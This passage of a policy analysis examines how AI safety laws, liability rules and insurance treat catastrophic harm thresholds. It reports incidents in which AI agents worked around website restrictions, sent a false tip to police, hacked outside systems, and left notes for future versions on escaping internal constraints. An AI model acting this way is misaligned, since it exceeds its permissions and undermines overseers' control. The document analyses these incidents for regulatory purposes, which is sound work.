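This is a good reason to keep ordinary chatbot harms out of a law on catastrophes, but the pathways already do that. The single-incident rule mostly excludes harms that do fit a pathway. For example, if a model gave 20 unconnected poisoners expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and each killed five people, the 100 deaths would not count. They would not have counted under the broader wording in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 either, because the poisoners had no common scheme. Legislators could fix this by counting all the harm that one model causes through the same pathway within a year.

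### The Minab school and the federal exclusion

During the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

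US forces were using Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) that Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. No public finding shows that any model contributed.

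If an investigation found that a frontier model had wrongly identified the school as a target, the strike would meet SB 53's threshold for deaths, since the death toll was more than twice that number. But the law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so whether the strike counted would also depend on whether it was lawful. An attack on a school can be a war crime or a mistake, depending on what the attackers knew and what precautions they took. An AI developer would struggle to judge this, especially if the evidence is classified.

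SB 53 also doesn't specify what "activity" refers to. If it means the military campaign as a whole, the exclusion might cover an unlawful strike within a lawful war. If it means the individual strike, the exclusion would cover only lawful strikes.

A court might never need to decide this, because the strike would probably fail the pathway condition. A missile strike is neither a CBRN attack nor a cyberattack, and officers who approve a target are exercising oversight. It is debatable whether that oversight was meaningful, since Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, although many officers could have shared the work. Even if it wasn't, the conduct would also have to be one of the listed crimes if a human had committed it, and a mistaken wartime strike is not usually murder.

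Other definitions make exceptions for war. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and insurers have long excluded war from ordinary policies.

California's drafters can reply, with good reason, that a state can't regulate how the federal government fights wars. A court would probably strike down any part of the law that tried to. Congress, military courts and international law are better suited to that task, although none of them guarantees that the public will find out what happened.

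The reply is much weaker for the FRONTIER Act, which copies the exclusion, because Congress can regulate the military's use of AI. Congress could require developers to assess the catastrophic risks of military use and report them to a committee with access to classified information, so that secrets would not become public.

### Models that act outside their instructions

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

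In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic had to report the actions under SB 53. Nobody was injured, so they don't qualify as a harmful loss of control. The item on deception doesn't require an injury, but it has several other conditions:

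- The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer. The false tip could have misled the police, but it was not aimed at Anthropic.
- The model must do so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Working around a restriction on a website might not meet this condition.
- The deception must happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of ordinary web browsing would not be designed to elicit deception, so actions during such a test could still count.
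- The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. It would be hard to show this from a message that went straight to a spam folder.

A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police much. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period starts only once the developer knows or reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company that doesn't notice what its model has done hasn't missed the deadline. To shorten the delay, a law would have to require better monitoring as well as faster reports.

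OpenAI's compliance framework provides for internal reviews of a wider range of events. The company's incident response plan uses its own broad definitions, and staff investigate an event before checking whether any law requires a report. This order makes sense, because engineers should not have to decide whether an event meets a legal definition before they look into it. But the public may never hear about events that the company isn't legally required to report.

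The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 was much more serious than a false tip. It resembled the invented case of the escaped model, except that OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's systems. California nevertheless said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to veto his earlier bill, SB 1047, in favor of a narrower law.

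Requiring actual harm fits badly with the purpose of reporting, although the drafters would originally have defended it as a way to keep out trivial reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained in 2025 that governments need to hear about such incidents so that they can intervene "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes".

Few people still defend the narrow version. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on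 serious incidents.

The drafters can still point out that the state has other tools besides the reporting rule. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company for more details about the security of its models. On November 16 he sued, saying that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). An event can therefore fall outside the reporting rule and still end up in court.

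But the lawsuit came four months after the hack, and this hack was already public. An attorney general can't investigate an escape that nobody discloses. The state could close most of the gap by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computers, whether or not anyone is injured. Companies would have to report the Hugging Face hack under that rule, but not every blocked request or false message.

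### Are most of the 2026 Claude models frontier models?

The escaped model in the invented case had used more than 10^26 operations, but many real models have not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

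If that is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are probably not frontier models under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. This is an inference from Anthropic's statement and the text of the laws, not an official ruling. California's law counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes, according to the text on the legal database CounselStack. If Anthropic counted only the original run, some of its models might still exceed the threshold.

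Anthropic appears to have counted the later training too. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a clarification on Twitter confirmed this. A commenter there adds that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

When a developer builds a new model by modifying an older one, the legal count includes the operations used for both. If the older model used 7 × 10^25 operations and the modifications used another 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the new model is a frontier model. If Anthropic counted only the new operations for some models, those models could exceed the legal threshold even though the company's figure is below it.

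Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, just one frontier model. But the most important duties apply to each model separately. Anthropic would not have to summarize its catastrophic risk assessment when it released a smaller model, or report an incident involving that model, even if someone died. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. Anthropic publishes risk assessments anyway, but other companies might not.

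The smaller Claude models could still be classified as having systemic risk under EU law, which has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Anthropic's voluntary policy could also cover them, because its thresholds depend on capabilities.

The compute threshold may also have excluded the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, California would have had to cover smaller models, as well as remove the injury requirement, to make the hack reportable.

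SB 53's drafters anticipated this, so the law requires an annual review of the threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025. They can also argue that a compute threshold is clear to developers, while a capability threshold would require tests that people might dispute.

Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a model crosses a compute threshold, because the leading developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's would have some downside for the company. For most of 2026, outsiders therefore had little way of knowing which Claude models the law covered.

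Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that such a threshold could raise costs for smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* also reports his claim that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the level of leading models.

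The lower threshold could apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which would easily answer the objection about small companies. SB 53 already uses that revenue test for its heavier duties. Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the comparison with leading models. If some models that advanced the frontier used fewer than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the lower threshold of 10^25.

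A lower compute threshold would still work only temporarily, because algorithms will keep improving. Legislators could combine the two approaches by covering any model above 10^25 operations and any smaller model that performs as well on agreed tests. The European Commission can already designate smaller models in a similar way. The tests would cause some disputes, but only about models below the compute threshold.

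### Harms that build up gradually

Some harms accumulate gradually, without any single incident. Suppose doctors across a country use a model to check prescriptions, and a subtle error leads to ten extra deaths a month. No hospital sees more than one of them, so nobody notices the pattern for two years. By then 240 people have died, nearly five times the number in SB 53's threshold.

The deaths would not count under SB 53 because they come from many separate prescriptions and fit none of the pathways the law lists. They would also fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines it. Anthropic's definition seems to require a threat to global systems, which even a much larger death toll would not pose. A catastrophe treaty with an hours clause would be of little use to the doctors' insurer, since only two or three deaths would fall within a 168-hour period.

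The EU's rules cover this case better. Each death could be a serious incident, and the total could have a significant impact on public health, which the definition of systemic risk includes. But the reporting deadline begins only when the developer learns of the model's involvement, which takes two years in this example. An AI exclusion in an insurance policy could apply to a claim over any of the deaths, however long the pattern took to emerge.

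Other gradual harms don't cause deaths that anyone can count. If millions of people came to rely on a few models for political news, and those models had the same slight bias, public opinion could shift over several elections. The EU's Code requires companies to consider manipulation of large populations, but its definition refers to "strategic" distortion, which suggests that someone or something is pursuing a goal, so an accidental bias might not count. The shift would not count under California's definition.

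The drafters reply that a law can't do everything. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described SB 53 in July 2025 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. A rule about incidents needs an event that happens at a particular time. Regulators of medicines and medical devices already look for slow patterns of harm, and they have better data for this than an emergency agency does. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a source of evidence for future policies rather than the final word.

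That reply works better for the faulty prescriptions than for the political bias. A health regulator could find the extra deaths by comparing patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors did not. No agency has a similar duty to measure how models affect public opinion. SB 53 won't fill this gap, because developers have to assess only the risks that fit its definition. Researchers could start to fill it if large developers published yearly figures on how many people use their models for medical, financial and political advice, along with the error rates they find. Lawmakers could require these figures without deciding how much slow harm amounts to a catastrophe.

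## What incentives do these thresholds create?

Most AI laws attach duties to catastrophic harm, so a developer benefits when a risk or an incident falls below the threshold. Illinois SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have reversed this incentive by protecting developers from lawsuits over the largest harms. Under a threshold this badly designed, a company can owe less for a worse disaster. OpenAI supported the bill for a time, but it never left committee.

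### A shield that begins at 100 casualties

The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets the threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages to property rights. A frontier model has to cause or "materially enable" the harm, either through a CBRN weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would owe nothing for such harm if it met three conditions:

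- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

The first condition leaves out negligence, the ordinary carelessness that most injury lawsuits are about. Suppose a developer tests a model carelessly, terrorists use it to help make a nerve agent, and courts award an average of $5 million per casualty.

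| Casualties | Developer owes without the shield | Developer owes with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $250 million | $250 million |
| 99 | $495 million | $495 million |
| 100 | $500 million | Nothing |
| 1,000 | $5 billion | Nothing |

With the shield, a developer would owe $495 million for 99 casualties but nothing for 100. A developer that injured someone to qualify would forfeit the shield, so the more realistic danger is that the shield would distort decisions about safety before an attack. Suppose a monitoring system would catch the terrorists partway through and limit the attack to 90 casualties instead of 1,000. The system would cut the developer's liability from $5 billion to $450 million without the shield, but raise it from nothing to $450 million with the shield. The developer might still install the system to save lives or protect its reputation, but it would have a financial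 reason not to.

Unlike California's SB 53, SB 3444 also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If 20 unconnected poisoners each used a model to kill five people, the 100 deaths would not count under SB 53, but under SB 3444 the developer could argue that they added up to critical harm and that it owed the families nothing. In court, the developer would have to argue that more people were badly hurt and the victims that fewer were, the reverse of what each side usually argues.

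The publishing conditions were easy to meet. A developer could redact its protocol, and could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The bill's careless wording deems a developer that does either to have complied with the whole subsection, including the condition about recklessness, so a reckless developer could at least try to claim the shield.

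A cap on damages would have avoided the sudden drop in liability. If developers owed at most $500 million, a disaster with 1,000 casualties would never cost them less than one with 99. But developers would still have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

### Why OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it

OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said in April that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, testified for the bill. According to Quartz (2026), she argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework.

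These reasons support consistent rules but don't explain why developers need immunity. Anthropic opposed the bill because of the immunity. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic would have qualified for the immunity too, so its opposition went against its immediate financial interest, though it may have gained from looking more responsible than a rival.

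Legal scholar Anat Lior of Drexel University was also critical, telling Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Cunningham himself wrote in an email to Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers, according to PPC Land (2026).

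In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield. In written testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer said that the company had been "silent" on that provision and that some people took this as an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept because the bill contained almost nothing else to support. It did not require anyone to publish anything, since the protocol and the report were only conditions for the shield. Cunningham had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

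The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and that was still the last action listed in July (BillTrack50, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, unless legislators revive it first. They passed SB 315 instead, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

SB 315 bars private lawsuits under the act, as does New York's law, according to Wilson Sonsini. This bar is much narrower than SB 3444's shield. The family of someone killed in an attack can't sue a developer for failing to publish a framework, but the bar does not stop them from suing for negligence.

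### A company can't pay more than it owns

Even without a liability shield, the threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent very large harms than smaller ones. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than its assets, so if it might cause more harm than it can pay for, it may take too little care, buy too little insurance and take on too many risky projects.

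Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $150 million safeguard would reduce the chance to 0.8%. The safeguard prevents $200 million in expected losses, so it is worth buying. The developer's decision depends on its assets and on the liability rule the courts apply. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which here means buying the safeguard.

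| Developer's assets | What the safeguard saves it under strict liability | What the safeguard saves it under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $20 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $40 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |

The poorest developer would not buy the safeguard under either rule, and the richest would buy it under both. The developer with $20 billion would buy it only under the negligence rule, because the safeguard then removes its liability instead of making a lawsuit slightly less likely. But the negligence rule works only if a court can tell afterwards which safeguard the developer should have had. That is difficult with a new technology, especially if only the developer understands its systems.

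The largest developers can pay for harm around SB 53's $1 billion threshold, as Anthropic showed with its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. They probably could not pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the level in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That includes Anthropic, despite its reported valuation of $900 billion in May, because the valuation mostly reflected investors' hopes for future profits. Those hopes would shrink after a disaster, when the company would need the money.

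### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, since they may be unable to pay afterward. When a company's model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the company would pay the victims' losses plus punitive damages based on the catastrophe that could have happened. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either.

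Suppose a certain kind of failure usually does $2 million of damage, but one time in 1,000 causes a $500 billion disaster. A developer with $10 billion in assets would leave $490 billion of the disaster's damage unpaid. Dividing that amount among the 999 smaller failures would add about $490 million to the $2 million owed for each. A developer that expected to pay $492 million for each smaller failure would have a strong reason to prevent the first one.

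To set punitive damages this way, a court would need to know the probability of disaster. If that probability were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the damages would fall from $490 million to about $490,000. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities for AI to within a factor of ten, and each side would hire experts who supported its own figure.

The US Constitution may also prevent an award this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be lawful. An award of nine times the damage in this example would be $18 million, less than 4% of what the proposal requires. But the Court has sometimes considered potential harm as well as actual harm, which would support Weil's proposal. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, a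 ratio of more than 500 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. A court might still hesitate to apply that reasoning to a $490 million award based on a very uncertain estimate.

Punitive damages would also make it expensive for developers to admit near misses. A developer that hid an incident could avoid a $490 million award, while the fine for not reporting it under SB 53 is at most $1 million. Weil's proposal would therefore need much stronger penalties for concealment. It also wouldn't cover near misses that hurt nobody, because there would be no victim to bring a lawsuit.

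### Compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) instead proposes securing the money beforehand, through a system like the one for nuclear power. Developers would have to carry insurance against "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit, whether or not it was careless.

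Insurers would then have money at stake, which would give them reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and press for better safety rules. Victims would know whom to sue. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told Politico that compulsory insurance would be "a decent step" because it would push insurers to work out the risks.

Requiring developers to insure against catastrophe would be difficult because insurers don't sell enough cover. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, less than a third of SB 53's threshold for property damage. Developers could not comply with a law that required $10 billion of cover, while a law that required $300 million would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uninsured.

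*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover the losses that private insurers can't, and charge developers fees that reflect their risk. The government would set these fees by surveying experts. But if one expert puts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the fair fee is either $500 million or $5 million, and an average of the two would be hard to defend.

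Weil objects to copying the nuclear system for a different reason: scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, and regulators enforce them, but there is no agreement on equivalent rules for AI. He told Politico that public cover without comparable regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Making only the developer liable could also make its customers more careless. A power company that gave an AI agent control of its network without basic checks might owe nothing for the resulting damage.

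Compulsory insurance still seems the better place to start. Legislators could require as much coverage as insurers already sell and raise the amount as the market grows, without asking a jury to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. But the early amounts would do little about the largest risks.

### Fines of up to $1 million

Under SB 53's penalty clause (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), large developers can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the money. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under this clause if they don't.

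New York and Illinois allow the same $1 million fine for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A $1 million fine is 0.1% of SB 53's damage threshold and 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

Suppose a company's framework promises an outside review before each release, and the review would delay a new model by a month. The company expects $200 million in sales from the model that month. If it skips the review, the fine for a single violation is at most $1 million, or half a percent of those sales. The state could collect more if each day or each user counted as a separate violation, but the clause does not define a violation.

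Comparing the fine with a $1 billion harm is somewhat unfair, because the fine is for broken promises and missing documents, not the harm itself. If a developer violated its framework and 60 people died as a result, their families could also sue, and the violation might help them prove negligence. At $5 million per death, the damages would total $300 million.

General laws have also given states more leverage than the fines do. A consumer-protection case, for example, does not depend on whether more than 50 people were hurt. In August 2026, a group of attorneys general warned in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. California sued the company in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and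 endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

Large developers may benefit from stricter rules. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's request in August to strengthen SB 53 might help prevent a catastrophe and also create an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI's models had hacked another company a month earlier, so it may have had motives other than protecting its market position.

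### Does SB 53 reward vaguer promises?

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable but sets no minimum for what the company must commit to in it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

Suppose one company promises not to release a model until its safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival promises only "appropriate safeguards". Both then release models that block 90%. The first company has broken its framework and can be fined, while the rival probably hasn't, although their safeguards are equally effective. The ban on misleading statements also encourages vague promises, because vague statements are hard to prove false.

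This problem arose within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project could make the allegation only because OpenAI's commitments were specific enough for an outsider to check.

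The frameworks published since January 2026 offer only weak evidence that companies have responded by promising less. Anthropic removed some unconditional promises from its voluntary policy in February, a month after SB 53 took effect. But some companies had already weakened their commitments in 2025, so the law may not have been the cause.

OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 is mixed evidence for the prediction. Contrary to the prediction, its tiers for weapons and cyberattacks are about as specific as the thresholds in the company's voluntary policy. However, most of its tiers for loss of control are labeled "exploratory", which would make it harder to accuse the company of breaking them. The company may also have used the label simply because those tiers are hard to test.

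A company could put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy so that the state can't fine it for breaking them, but this may not work. The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy could fit that definition whatever the company calls it. The company would argue that its framework is the document it published to comply with the law. A court would probably accept that if the two documents were clearly separate, but the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

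SB 53 discourages large developers from openly weakening their frameworks, because they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. This rule doesn't prevent a developer from writing a vague framework in the first place.

Illinois's audits will make violations easier to detect, but they could also strengthen companies' incentive to promise less. The auditors will check whether companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with undemanding standards will pass more easily. Legislators could fix this by adding a few minimum requirements, such as a test for each pathway and a stated result that would stop a release. California may be moving in that direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California,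 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards on November 18.

### Splitting, delaying and relabeling incidents

A developer can also respond to a threshold by changing how it describes an event. Suppose terrorists use a model's help to release nerve agent in two cities on the same day, killing 30 people in each. The attack exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50 only if it counts as one incident, so the developer has a reason to describe it as two. Under SB 3444, the developer would instead have a reason to combine the attack with others. No AI incident has yet been large enough to test this prediction.

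California's reporting deadline begins only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models closely takes on reporting duties that a less attentive company avoids. The attorneys general cited press reports of several warning signs before the Hugging Face hack. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and some earlier tests had involved disconnected monitoring systems. Employees reportedly struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once.

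None of this shows that OpenAI avoided looking for incidents so that it would have nothing to report. A company rushing to release models can neglect monitoring without thinking about SB 53. But the law should not leave developers better off for not knowing about incidents. Legislators could count the reporting deadline from when a developer knew or should have known of an incident, so that poor monitoring would no longer postpone it.

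Relabeling has more evidence behind it, although that evidence is also disputed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. After the hack, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that, on his reading, the model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached that level for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. If they were right, OpenAI avoided some expensive safeguards because it had given the model a lower label.

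Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. The incentive to choose a lower label did not stop the company from using the highest one, but it may have affected when it did so. An outside evaluator with access to the test results could settle such disputes sooner, as long as the company could not switch evaluators whenever it disliked the answer.

### Why insurers exclude what they can't measure

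An insurer that can't estimate a risk has a good reason to exclude it. Suppose a customer's AI agent could cause a $10 million loss, and the yearly chance is between 0.1% and 2%. A fair premium, before the insurer's expenses, is between $10,000 and $200,000. The insurer could lose heavily if it charges $10,000, but if it charges $200,000, careful customers will go without cover and most buyers will be those who know they are likely to need it. Excluding the risk avoids both problems and costs the insurer only the premium it might have earned.

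Insurers made many filings for AI exclusions in 2026, as this reasoning predicts, but they might have other reasons, such as wanting to sell AI cover separately.

The longer-term effects of excluding AI losses are less certain. Insurers learn to price a risk mainly by paying claims, so if they exclude AI losses, they will collect less of the data they need to start covering them. Exclusions also make it more likely that a company can't pay for the harm it causes. If an uninsured company with $2 million in assets causes a $10 million loss, the victims can recover at most a fifth of their losses from it. The company also has less reason to prevent the loss than it would if an insurer inspected its systems and charged it more for poor safeguards.
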